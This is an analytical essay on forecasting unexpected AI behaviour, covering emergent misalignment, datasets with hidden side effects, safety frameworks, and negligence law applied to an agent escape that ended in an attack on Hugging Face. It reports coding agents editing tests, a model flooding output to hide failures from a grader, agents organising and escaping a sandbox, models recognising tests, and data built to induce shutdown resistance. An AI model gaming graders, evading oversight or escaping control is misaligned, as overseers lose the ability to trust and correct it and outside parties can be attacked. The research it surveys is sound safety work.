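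A smooth metric gives warning only if someone has a reason to compute it, as the history of in-context learning illustrates. From 2019, OpenAI had the concept and trained models of several sizes, and Schaeffer and colleagues' arithmetic results suggest that edit distance or log-probability would have given useful warning about addition. Before 2019, anyone with a language model could have computed the measure of in-context learning that Olsson and colleagues later used, which needs only the loss at two places in a text, but nobody had a reason to compare the two. Wei and colleagues make a similar point about the present when they write that we "likely do not know the full scope" of tasks models can do from a prompt.

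Cheating by coding agents fits even better, because the formula for how training reinforces a hack gives a straight line. If the odds of a hack are multiplied by h/q in each round, then

log odds(n) = log odds(0) + n · log(h/q)

In the earlier example, the share of hacks went from 1 percent to 5, 20, 56 and 86 percent, which looks like a sudden loss of control. But the log odds rose by about 1.6 each time, from −4.6 to −3.0, −1.4, 0.2 and 1.8, so a developer could have predicted the last round from the first two. Real training is noisier, and the ratio of hacks that pass to honest attempts that pass changes as the agent improves. Pan and colleagues also found abrupt losses of true reward at critical network sizes, and no one has published an early sign of these losses that changes smoothly. The log odds also cover only the hacks that someone counts. OpenAI could have plotted the share of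 agents that edited their tests without learning that hundreds of agents were organizing on a message board.

Jailbreak transfer fits this pattern less well. A developer can measure how close its model comes to complying with a jailbreak found on another model by reading the probability that the reply opens with agreement. Zou and colleagues searched for their jailbreaks by raising that probability on open models. This gives earlier warning than waiting for a full failure. But there is no obvious trend to extrapolate, because transfer depends on which two models one compares, and differences in companies' defenses matter more than capability does. A smooth metric here measures a safety margin, from which a developer can learn that a model is nearly broken today but not when the next one will be.

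Emergent misalignment is the hardest case, because its category was unforeseen. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned open Qwen coding models on secure or insecure code and tested them every 10 training steps. They counted misaligned answers and also used a finer measure, the log-probability that a model assigned to misaligned answers, both in multiple-choice questions and in questions where one particular token decided whether the answer was misaligned.

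For about the first 40 steps, the log-probabilities changed quickly in both groups. After that they kept rising steadily in the models trained on insecure code, but leveled off or fell in the models trained on secure code. The two groups already differed in their skill at writing insecure code before step 40, and that skill went on improving. Misaligned answers remained fairly rare in these models, at a few percent, so the log-probabilities show a change that a small sample of answers might miss.

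A developer watching these curves could have seen misalignment growing well before a user encountered it. But harmless training also moved the measure during the first 40 steps, so an alarm set on any early change would have gone off for both groups, and the developer might have learned to ignore it. Comparing against models trained on secure code solves this problem but requires a second training run. A more basic problem is that Betley and colleagues built the measure after they had discovered the behavior, and a developer who fine-tunes a model to write code would otherwise have no reason to record the log-probability of advising someone to hire a hitman.

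However, an odd result in a general measurement sometimes leads a curious person to discover its cause. The formation of induction heads left a visible bump in the loss curve, and anyone who investigated it could have discovered a mechanism that nobody had named. The loss curve alone did not end the ignorance, but it gave researchers a place to look. Odd results can also fail to lead researchers to the cause, as happened for years with NASA's low ozone readings.

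### Whether loss already measures everything

Someone might object that developers do not need to name each behavior, because every ability that helps a model predict text lowers its loss. Du and colleagues found that loss predicted scores on 12 quite different tests. Pachocki proposes comparing loss between companies and using it to inform shared safety standards. Loss is worth tracking because it measures a model's general strength in a way that is hard to saturate, and a sudden drop is a reason for everyone to test more carefully.

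But three of the four surprises depend on what happens after pretraining. Coding agents learn to hack during reinforcement learning, emergent misalignment appears during fine-tuning, and a jailbreak defeats refusals that developers add through further training. Pretraining loss cannot reflect these changes because researchers measure it before they happen. Kaplan (2026) makes the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but warns that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage.

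Models with similar pretraining loss can differ widely in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence in April that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, and attributed this to reasoning models. Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. A limit based on loss could therefore push development toward reinforcement learning, the stage where coding agents learn to cheat.

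Even within pretraining, a low loss does not show which behaviors a model has. Du and colleagues could link a loss of 2.2 to exam questions because they had tested their models on the exams. They could not have known from the loss alone that math word problems were about to become possible, let alone anything about a task they had not tested.

### Whether alignment can have a smooth metric

The opposite objection is that misbehavior has no agreed continuous measure, so the mirage argument applies to arithmetic but not to the surprises people fear. This objection has some merit, because people agree on what counts as the next word in a text or the right answer to a sum, but someone has to judge whether an answer is hostile or merely odd. Domingues and colleagues' benchmark also showed that a single overall rate can reveal little about any one behavior.

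Smooth measures are still worth using, because a developer can plot several side by side, such as one for deception and one for hostility, and say how it calculated each. People will disagree about which matters most, but that is ambiguity, and everyone can still see when one of the curves starts to climb.

A worse difficulty is that models may behave differently when someone measures them. METR's *Notes* summarizes a November 2026 study in which Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. Loss curves do not have this problem, because text does not change when a model predicts it. But if the log-probability of a harmful answer stays flat over several generations of models, the models may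 have remained well behaved, or they may have become better at recognizing that the question is a test.

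## Experiments on predicting surprises in advance

A smooth metric helps only after someone has identified the behavior to measure. When a behavior comes from fine-tuning, developers can examine the data before training. If a person or an AI model could read a dataset and predict what a model would learn from it, developers could avoid some surprises.

Such a prediction would have helped Anthropic, which trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on data about business skills. After the model's release, Anthropic discovered that this data had made it more dishonest. Developers already know to test for dishonesty, so the surprise was that training on business skills would cause it.

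For its next model, Opus 4.8, Anthropic left out this part of the training, which also covered resistance to hostile agents. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports a tenfold drop in overconfidence on one test and no misreporting of flawed results on another. But Opus 4.8 was worse than Opus 4.7 at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. In tests where the models operated a computer without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 7.1 percent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.5 percent against Opus 4.7. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, thinks the missing training is the likely reason. That is plausible, though the test had only 14 scenarios and the two models differ in other ways.

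### Searching for innocent-looking data

Researchers studying such side effects had only about 90 examples, which they had built by hand or found by accident. In one, training on outdated names for birds made a model answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues at Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley automated the search in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026). They looked for datasets with three properties and measured each one separately.

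A dataset elicits a chosen behavior if fine-tuning a model on it makes the model show that behavior more often. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on about 150 questions and answers, then asked it 75 to 96 test questions, most of which did not mention the behavior. An AI judge scored each reply 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. A dataset counted as eliciting the behavior only if the average score was above the range expected from the original model and at least three replies showed the behavior.

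Naturalness means that the data looks like ordinary material for training a chatbot. An AI judge compared two datasets at a time. Its single verdicts were unreliable, and reversing the order of the two changed the winner in 42 percent of the pairs where it had a clear preference both times. The researchers therefore put each dataset through 16 comparisons and calculated a rating like those in chess:

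rating = 1500 + 400 · log₁₀ s

Here s is the dataset's estimated strength, and a dataset of strength s beats one of strength t with probability s/(s + t). A dataset with a 400-point lead wins about ten comparisons out of eleven.

A dataset's effect is surprising if readers of the data fail to predict it. Ye and colleagues measured this in two formats, with AI models as auditors. In the multiple-choice format, three versions of GPT-5.6 each read a dataset and picked one behavior from a list of eight. In the open-ended format, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote up to four guesses without a list, and a judge compared them with the behavior the data was meant to produce.

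It is hard to get all three properties at once. The easiest way to make a model threaten its users is to train it on threats, which any reader would notice. One of the four search methods imitates evolution. An AI model writes short descriptions of possible datasets, another writes the examples, and the researchers fine-tune a model on each dataset. The best descriptions survive, and the AI model makes small changes to them to produce the next generation. The score that decides survival is

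fitness = benignness^0.8 · elicitation^0.2

where benignness combines three AI judgments of how harmless and ordinary the data looks. Suppose an innocent-looking dataset has a benignness of 0.95 and an elicitation of 0.2, and a suspicious one has 0.5 and 0.9. Their scores are 0.70 and 0.56, so the innocent-looking one wins despite its much weaker effect. The evolutionary search fine-tuned models on about 190,000 datasets in total.

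The other methods start from existing data. One trains a model to rewrite ordinary answers, rewarding it when the rewrites push the target model toward the behavior. Another takes a model that has the unwanted trait, collects its answers to everyday questions, and removes every answer that hints at the trait. The last searches a large collection and keeps the examples whose answers become more probable when a model is told to have the trait. It contributed only four datasets.

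A long search scored by AI judges will also find candidates that exploit the judges' blind spots, which is a form of reward hacking. Ye and colleagues therefore rescored the results with stronger models that the search had not used. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 still qualified.

### What the datasets do

The collection covers eight behaviors: encouraging self-harm, encouraging drunk driving, threatening the user, resisting shutdown, acting like a person from the past, becoming distressed at criticism, favoring academic careers, and siding with a superior alien civilization against humanity. One dataset has answers about how to thicken a beef stew, how to fix a printer, and who designed the Hagia Sophia. A model fine-tuned on it leaned toward encouraging self-harm in its replies to 5 of 80 test questions. All three multiple-choice auditors failed to identify this effect.

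Effects this small are common in the collection, and some are unstable. When the researchers fine-tuned new copies of the model on 540 datasets from a later, extended release, only 66 percent of the datasets produced the intended behavior again under a stricter test.

Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned five other models on every dataset, the largest with 14 billion weights. For 72 percent of the datasets, the behavior became more common in all five. This suggests that the effects come largely from the data and not from quirks of one small model, so it makes sense to try to predict them by reading the data. The share was 84 percent for datasets that all the auditors identified but 53 percent for those that none did, so the most surprising effects carried over less often.

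The 72 percent figure is probably somewhat inflated. Ye and colleagues later found that fine-tuning on ordinary chatbot data pushed some behaviors past their original threshold, which compared a model only with itself before fine-tuning. The transfer test used the same kind of threshold, so some of the effects that carried over may be ones that almost any fine-tuning would produce. The extended release, with 6,915 datasets and 18 behaviors, corrects for this by also comparing each dataset with random samples of ordinary data.

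### Researchers against a model

To find out whether people would do better than the AI auditors, Ye and colleagues recruited 25 machine learning researchers, most at PhD level. Each read eight datasets, plus one with an obvious effect as an attention check, and chose from the eight behaviors. Four failed the check. The other 21 made 168 predictions and typically spent two to three minutes on each.

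In 63 percent of trials, they named a behavior that the data induced. GPT-5.6 Sol, working on the same 64 datasets, did so in 86 percent. Random guessing from the list of eight behaviors would have been right half the time, because each dataset had several effects. After the trial, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned two more models on each dataset and found that every dataset also induced at least one behavior it had not been designed for. They then decided to accept these behaviors as correct answers too.

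Under the original scoring, which counted only the intended behavior as correct, the researchers were right in 21 percent of trials and the model in 57 percent. Guessing at random would be right in 12.5 percent. The last column of the table gives the score for always answering "resisting shutdown", a behavior that 43 of the 64 datasets induced.

| What counts as correct | Random guess | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol | Always "resisting shutdown" |
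|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the intended behavior | 12.5% | 21% | 57% | 12.5% |
| Any behavior the data induced | 50% | 63% | 86% | About 67% |

Someone who never looked at the data would therefore have beaten the experts under the looser scoring. The model also benefited, because when it missed the intended behavior it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which accounts for most of the rise from 57 to 86 percent. Ye and colleagues suspect that shutdown resistance is so common because fine-tuning makes the small model engage with questions about being switched off instead of giving stock disclaimers.

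The looser scoring is fairer to a forecaster who names a real effect, while the strict scoring better shows whether reading the data helped. The model did far better than the researchers under both. The researchers beat chance by 13 points under one and 8 under the other, a difference too small to mean much in a trial of this size. They were more accurate when they said they were more confident. They also did worst on the datasets that had fooled the AI auditors, which suggests that the automatic measure of surprise captures something people experience too.

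### What each format measures

The multiple-choice format tests prediction under uncertainty, because the eight listed behaviors are the only possible answers. The test is also easier than a developer's real task, because the participants knew that each dataset had an effect. A developer with a new dataset would first have to work out whether it has any side effect.

The open-ended format comes closer to ignorance because the auditor has to think of the category. For 19 percent of the datasets, none of Claude Opus 4.8's guesses matched the intended behavior at all, and for another 19 percent at least one matched fully. For the rest, the best guess was a partial or weak match. Some of the complete misses correctly predicted a different effect. In the sample of 540 datasets, the share with no match fell from 9 to 2 percent when the researchers also accepted guesses that matched other behaviors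 the data induced.

But even when an auditor misses a behavior completely, only the auditor is ignorant of it. Ye and colleagues knew about the behavior, because they had chosen it, defined it and built a test for it before the search began. The format therefore measures something like institutional ignorance. Nobody can score a forecaster on a behavior that no one has thought of, because there would be no test for it. When the researchers ran tests for all 18 behaviors on the 540 datasets, 96 percent of the datasets that still had their intended effect also had at least one other, and the average was four. There is no reason to think the 18 tests covered every effect.

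The human trial used only the list. Whether experts would think of these behaviors unprompted is still unknown.

### Forecasting before training

Chen and colleagues also started from a list of outcomes, 16 kinds of misbehavior, but they asked about each one separately and allowed "no" as an answer. They fitted their forecaster to results from 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones with datasets it had not seen, much as a developer would have to use it. Misbehavior increased in about 22 percent of the test cases, so a forecaster that always predicted no change would have been right about 78 percent of the time but would have missed every increase.

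They also found that the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of model or the kind of misbehavior, which fits Ye and colleagues' evidence that side effects mostly come from the data. Models did worse than chance at forecasting how fine-tuning would affect them. These models were weaker than the other forecasters, so the result may only show that they are poor at forecasting.

Chen and colleagues tested whether their forecast could improve training data by using it to remove suspicious examples from 1,000 conversations in UltraChat, a public chat dataset, that had already passed OpenAI's checks. On multiple-choice tests, models trained on the cleaned data picked up less misbehavior than models trained on the full set. In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, concerning behavior rose by 0.09 points after training on the cleaned data and 0.13 after training on the full set, but the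 difference was within the margin of error. Developers could use the forecast as a warning to look more closely at their data, but the evidence doesn't yet support relying on it for cleaning.

Other researchers have trained models to predict how they would generalize from fine-tuning. Showing a model some of the training examples in a prompt is a poor way to predict the effects of fine-tuning, because insecure code in a prompt does not cause the broad misalignment that fine-tuning on it does. The researchers therefore fine-tuned copies of a model on advice in various fields, recorded how the copies answered questions in other fields, and trained the original model to give the same answers after only reading the examples. A model with 4 billion weights predicted the answers fairly well, even for fields left out of this training, but one with half a billion did not.

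They considered bad advice an easy case, since anyone who has seen emergent misalignment a few times can guess the pattern. They then tried to test odder effects, such as a model adopting a historical persona after training on harmless trivia, but found no unpredictable effects in models with up to 14 billion weights. The collection from Ye and colleagues could provide the missing test cases, because its effects appear in a model with only 1.7 billion weights.

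Chen and colleagues suggest forecasting misbehavior that is not on the list by predicting whether a dataset will cause any misalignment, without saying which kind. Their forecaster already rates how strongly a dataset pushes a model toward misbehavior in general, and this rating had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of kinds that actually appeared. They propose testing the idea by hiding some kinds of misbehavior from the forecaster during its training and checking whether it still flags datasets that cause them. If it does, a developer could avoid a harm that nobody had named, much as a regulator can by screening chemicals for persistence.

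### Looking for behaviors nobody listed

A developer can also search a finished model for surprises. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, July 2026) catalogs more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior in six open models, with over 175,000 transcripts. The researchers looked for prompts that trigger bad replies, either by using access to a model's internals to alter prompts gradually or by generating and testing huge numbers of them. One model made a sexual advance to a user who had asked how to clean grout. Another answered in Russian when asked in English about sacrificing a passenger on a lifeboat, and the researchers cannot yet explain why.

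The search still depends on human-written descriptions of behavior. An AI judge checks each reply against a list of yes-or-no questions that define the behavior, and an automatic search exploits any gap in that definition. An early version of the self-harm judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. People had to review transcripts and correct the definitions over several rounds. The method is therefore very good at finding unexpected situations where a known kind of behavior occurs, but less suited to finding new kinds of behavior.

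Searches that start from a vaguer signal have a better chance of finding something new. OpenAI uses AI judges to search millions of conversations for problems, guided by signs of user dissatisfaction. Its models were about twice as likely to break the company's published rules for model behavior in conversations where the user's mood got worse. That shows the signal helps find known problems, since the rules were written in advance. The signal would miss flattery that users enjoy.

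Anthropic similarly sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from Opus 4.8's reinforcement learning. An AI model summarized them and rated each summary for anything surprising or concerning, and researchers read the results. In roughly one episode in a thousand, the model strayed from the task and tried to guess what would please a grader.

Separate monitoring of Anthropic's internal use found a stranger case. An AI grader kept sending Opus 4.8 back to work because some tests were failing, but the grader could see only the last 400 kilobytes of the record. The model stopped writing the word "failed" and produced a large amount of clean output to push the earlier failures out of the grader's view. Developers had known about agents that deceive their graders since well before 2026, so this was a new form of a foreseen problem. It still needed a specific fix, such as giving the grader the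 test results directly.

Once someone reports a behavior that nobody had described before, it moves from ignorance to uncertainty for later models, and researchers can measure it. Chowdhury and colleagues generated many replies to each kind of prompt and found the behavior in anywhere from about 1 percent to nearly all of them, so for those models and prompts it is already close to risk in the strict sense. These rates do not apply to the next model, but a company that builds on one of the six models has good reason to expect its own model to inherit some of the failures.

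The finding does not show that anyone could have predicted the behavior. It may also leave the mechanism unexplained, as with the Russian reply, in which case developers of unrelated models have a test to run but little reason to expect a particular result. A developer who has never seen the catalog is still surprised, but the surprise now counts as institutional ignorance. With a list of 1,300 patterns, somebody will probably find an entry that looks like a warning after some future accident, even if the entry was too vague to test for.

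## What the verdict changes for safety rules and liability

Developers can write a rule in advance for something they know could go wrong, even if they don't know when it will happen. They can't do this for behavior nobody has described, so they need precautions that work without a list of dangers. The verdict also matters after an accident, because courts often ask whether the harm was foreseeable before they assign blame.

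### Thresholds, repeated tests and forecasts

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and defines two levels for each. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the "High" level if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches the "Critical" level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI has promised to halt development of a model at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

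Thresholds suit a danger that is foreseen but whose timing is unknown, because nobody has to predict when a model will cross them. But the developer has to test often enough that a model can't go from no warning to dangerous between two tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms). The tests were meant to give a warning at about one-sixth of the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning level at one test and has four times as much effective compute by the next, so it sets off the warning with a factor of 1.5 to spare. If the company tested only at every eightfold increase, the model could become dangerous before the next test.

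This arithmetic assumes that ability grows steadily with compute, and an abrupt change like those Pan and colleagues found could use up the whole buffer at once. Tests can also underestimate a model, because better tools and prompts may later improve its performance. OpenAI therefore treats any single test result as a lower bound. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company complies with California and European law, adds that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it could not rule this out. That seems the right response to an unknown onset, although some users will get a more restricted model than necessary.

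OpenAI also uses forecasts to act early. It starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, and requires extra protection during development for models it forecasts will become Critical. These forecasts can fail when a trend changes, as OpenAI's pretraining trend did in 2026.

Testing for a named danger can also cause harm. OpenAI tests a version of its model that almost never refuses, to find out the most a malicious user could get from it. The attack on Hugging Face began during a hacking test that mainly used an unreleased prototype. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones. Safeguards that start at release do little to protect outsiders from an accident during testing.

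### What the frameworks provide for unlisted risks

OpenAI used to have an explicit plan for dangers that nobody had named. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) has a section called "Unknown unknowns", which says the list of tracked risks is "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promises a continual search for new categories. Aleksander Madry, who led the work, described these in a statement to US senators as risks that OpenAI "might not yet realize" it should be tracking. According to *Frontier risk and preparedness*, the search included a public contest that offered $25,000 in credits to each of up to ten people who identified less obvious dangers. In the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry argued that some unknown unknowns would turn up only once people were using the models, no matter how long clever people thought about them beforehand.

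The 2025 version has no such section. It instead has five "Research Categories" for dangers that OpenAI is not yet ready to track: acting for long periods without human direction, deliberately underperforming on tests, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. These are all dangers that people have already foreseen. To move onto the main list, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Plausible" means that someone can identify how the harm would come about, so a risk that nobody has thought of can't be plausible or measurable. OpenAI revises the list when it learns something significant, but its rules for choosing categories no longer include a search for unknown ones.

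OpenAI (2026) still describes this document as the foundation of its approach. The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* covers "foreseeable and material" risks, a phrase from California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It sorts these risks into cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A danger that nobody has foreseen yet falls outside that definition.

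Other companies also work from lists. In 2024 Anthropic set thresholds for weapons and automated AI research, and kept a separate list of capabilities that needed more investigation, such as cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, defines "critical capability levels" for several kinds of misuse, speeding up AI research, and models that might evade human control. Both companies expected to revise their lists, but neither based its main commitments on finding missing categories.

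The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names the same four categories that OpenAI now uses. Companies that sign it also agree to look for other risks that could be systemic, drawing on incidents and experience with similar models, and their evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behavior. This is the clearest requirement in any of these texts to search beyond the list. It is hard to enforce because a regulator can check that a company searched but can't easily judge how well.

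### Precautions that need no list

Monitoring can find a problem nobody has named only if it covers more than the named ones. The European Environment Agency volume shows how officials can mistake a lack of monitoring for good news. British officials identified mad cow disease in 1986 but did not start research on whether cows passed it to their calves until 1989, and it turned out that they did. Nobody surveyed how many infected but healthy-looking cattle were entering the food chain, yet the government kept reassuring the public that there was no evidence of harm.

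In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. Researchers already knew about this behavior, but the company's release tests did not measure it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the test scores looked good. Users complained, and the company withdrew it within days. The complaints served as open-ended monitoring, and OpenAI could withdraw the update quickly because the model ran on its own servers.

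A developer can't withdraw a model whose weights people have already downloaded. The European Environment Agency editors recommend considering irreversibility even when nobody knows what the consequences will be. For AI, this favors releasing a model in stages, first to a small group, then to the public through the company's servers, and only later, if at all, as a download. Open weights also help outsiders discover problems, and much of the research on emergent misalignment depended on them, so irreversibility is more a reason to delay releasing weights than to keep them secret.

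One problem with staged release is that the first users are in effect test subjects. The editors consider using the "world as a laboratory" increasingly problematic as the effects of human activity spread and become harder to reverse. A small first stage limits the damage but also makes rare behaviors less likely to appear.

Incident reports let companies learn from one another. Under the European Code, the deadline for a first report ranges from 2 to 15 days, depending on the damage. The duty to report depends on the harm, not on the kind of behavior that caused it, so a company has to report even harm from behavior that nobody had listed in advance.

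Regulators can also screen for general properties. For chemicals, the editors suggested persistence, spread and novelty as warning signs. For an AI system, the closest equivalents are probably whether people can shut it down or recall it, how many copies run at once, what they can reach, and whether they can communicate with one another. This screen would have flagged the July run for its scale and its route to the internet, even if no one had imagined that hundreds of agents might join forces. It would also flag many harmless runs, so a flag makes more sense as a reason for tighter isolation and closer monitoring than for a ban.

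One known harm can be a sign of others. The editors note that obvious short-term effects of asbestos, benzene and sulfur dioxide came before the less obvious long-term ones, sometimes by decades. By the same reasoning, a model caught cheating on its tests deserves a wider examination. But the absence of an early sign doesn't rule out harm. There was no such sign with CFCs or mad cow disease, and a model that has behaved well so far may still have a serious flaw.

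### Foreseeability in negligence

In English and American law, people are generally liable for negligence if they fail to take reasonable care and this causes a kind of harm they could reasonably have foreseen. They can be liable even if they could not have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen.

The leading British case is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended under a canvas shelter, surrounded by paraffin lamps. Two boys, aged eight and ten, went exploring, and one of the lamps fell into the hole. The paraffin vaporized and exploded, and the younger boy fell in and was badly burned. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable even though nobody could have expected the explosion, because it was a variant of a foreseeable accident, a child being burned by a lamp.

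Soon afterwards, the Court of Appeal in London decided *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* the other way. A worker let an asbestos-cement cover slip into a vat of extremely hot liquid. A splash was foreseeable, but no splash hurt anyone. A minute or two later, the heat changed the cover chemically, and the liquid erupted and burned another worker. The court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, so the employer was not liable.

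In *Doughty*, burns from a hot liquid could easily have counted as one kind of harm, as burns from a lamp did in *Hughes*. The courts faced the level-of-description problem. Under the rule used here, a description is specific enough if it would be enough to design a safeguard. That rule supports the decision in *Hughes*, since guarding the manhole would have prevented both ordinary burns and the explosion. It fits *Doughty* less well, because securing the cover would have prevented both the splash and the eruption. Lawyers have long found the two decisions hard to reconcile.

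California courts consider foreseeability at two levels. Under the state supreme court's decision in *Ballard v. Uribe* (1986), a judge deciding whether there is a duty of care should consider whether that category of careless conduct is likely enough to cause the kind of harm that occurred. The jury then considers the particular defendant and the particular injury. A jury can therefore find that a defendant took reasonable care even when the harm was foreseeable in general.

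Suppose that in 2024 a company had fine-tuned a chatbot on faulty code, and the chatbot had then advised a user to hire a hitman. A court might well have considered harmful advice a foreseeable kind of harm. But the company would have had a good argument that it was not careless, because nobody described emergent misalignment until February 2025. After that, the argument would have been much weaker.

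### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company days later.

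The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under the law of public nuisance, which Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes as covering interference with rights that a community shares. Foreseeability matters differently under these laws than it would in a negligence suit. If OpenAI misled the public about its oversight, it could lose under the Unfair Competition Law even if nobody could have foreseen the attack. For public nuisance, foreseeability may not be enough, because in a 2017 case about lead paint, a California appeals court required proof that the manufacturers had actually known of the hazard.

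Negligence law would still be a fair test of whether the attack was foreseeable, and OpenAI's own documents support the state's case. In April 2025, fifteen months before the attack, the *Preparedness Framework* warned that models able to get around sandboxes and monitoring could undermine OpenAI's ability to control every other risk. It gave a cyberattack that no human directs as an example of long-range autonomy. OpenAI could answer, as the employer did in *Doughty*, that a conspiracy of hundreds of agents is a different kind of event, and that even specialists did not expect one. But the harm was a break-in at another company, and better isolation would have prevented it whether one agent or 700 took part. The attack therefore looks more like the explosion in *Hughes*. The remaining question would be whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable, which depends on allegations that the state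 has yet to prove.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri says that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also points to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions. His first point may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but foreseeability is easier to prove if every major lab had identified the challenge. The point is also a limited defense of OpenAI's precautions. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying radios, although few tugs had them at the time, because a whole industry can lag behind what is prudent.

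OpenAI had also called the attack "unprecedented". That can be true of a foreseeable event, since every foreseen danger has a first occurrence.

The state wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up any profits from the alleged violations, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. According to Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be much higher if the court counted misled customers instead, but court-ordered changes would probably matter more than the penalties. If the figures are right, they also show the limits of voluntary incident reporting, because other developers could not learn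 from the incidents OpenAI did not disclose.

Another case, which concerns ChatGPT rather than the July attack, may test negligence directly. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida's suit, filed in June, includes negligence and strict liability among its ten counts.

### Ignorance as an excuse, and as a reason to forbid

The law already limits companies' ability to escape blame by pleading ignorance. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an American appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and expected them to keep up with research. Institutional ignorance is therefore a poor excuse, at least for companies that sell products. Societal ignorance is a better excuse, but only until the first report of a behavior is published, which puts every developer on notice.

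If California wins partly because OpenAI spent a decade warning about AI cyberattacks, other companies' lawyers may advise them to publish fewer warnings. The expert standard reduces this incentive when outsiders have published the same warning, because staying silent would not protect the company. But it doesn't help with dangers that only the company can see, such as agents exchanging messages in its own training runs. For those, a legal duty to report incidents is more useful than a lawsuit afterwards. The phrase "foreseeable and material" creates a similar incentive for companies to look for fewer dangers, since they would then foresee fewer, unless the law also requires them to look.

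The opposite worry is that ignorance could justify any restriction, because no developer can prove that a model has no unknown dangers. On November 12, 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Their case rests on a known category of harm rather than unknown dangers. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with incidents that had already happened, including the Hugging Face attack and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The dispute is over whether a halt is a proportionate response.

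The European Environment Agency editors, who reject "blanket opposition to innovation", want regulators to match precautions to the scale of possible harm, examine claimed benefits as carefully as risks, and state how much proof they need before acting. Their examples of levels of proof range from a "scientifically based suspicion" to "beyond reasonable doubt". A regulator might reasonably require better isolation for a large agent test on suspicion alone, since isolation is a small burden compared with a break-in, but ask for much stronger evidence before stopping development at five companies.

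A restriction based on ignorance should also set conditions that a developer can meet, such as proving that its test environment has no route to the internet or that it can withdraw a model within an hour. Requiring proof that nothing remains unknown would be a permanent ban, because no developer can ever provide it.
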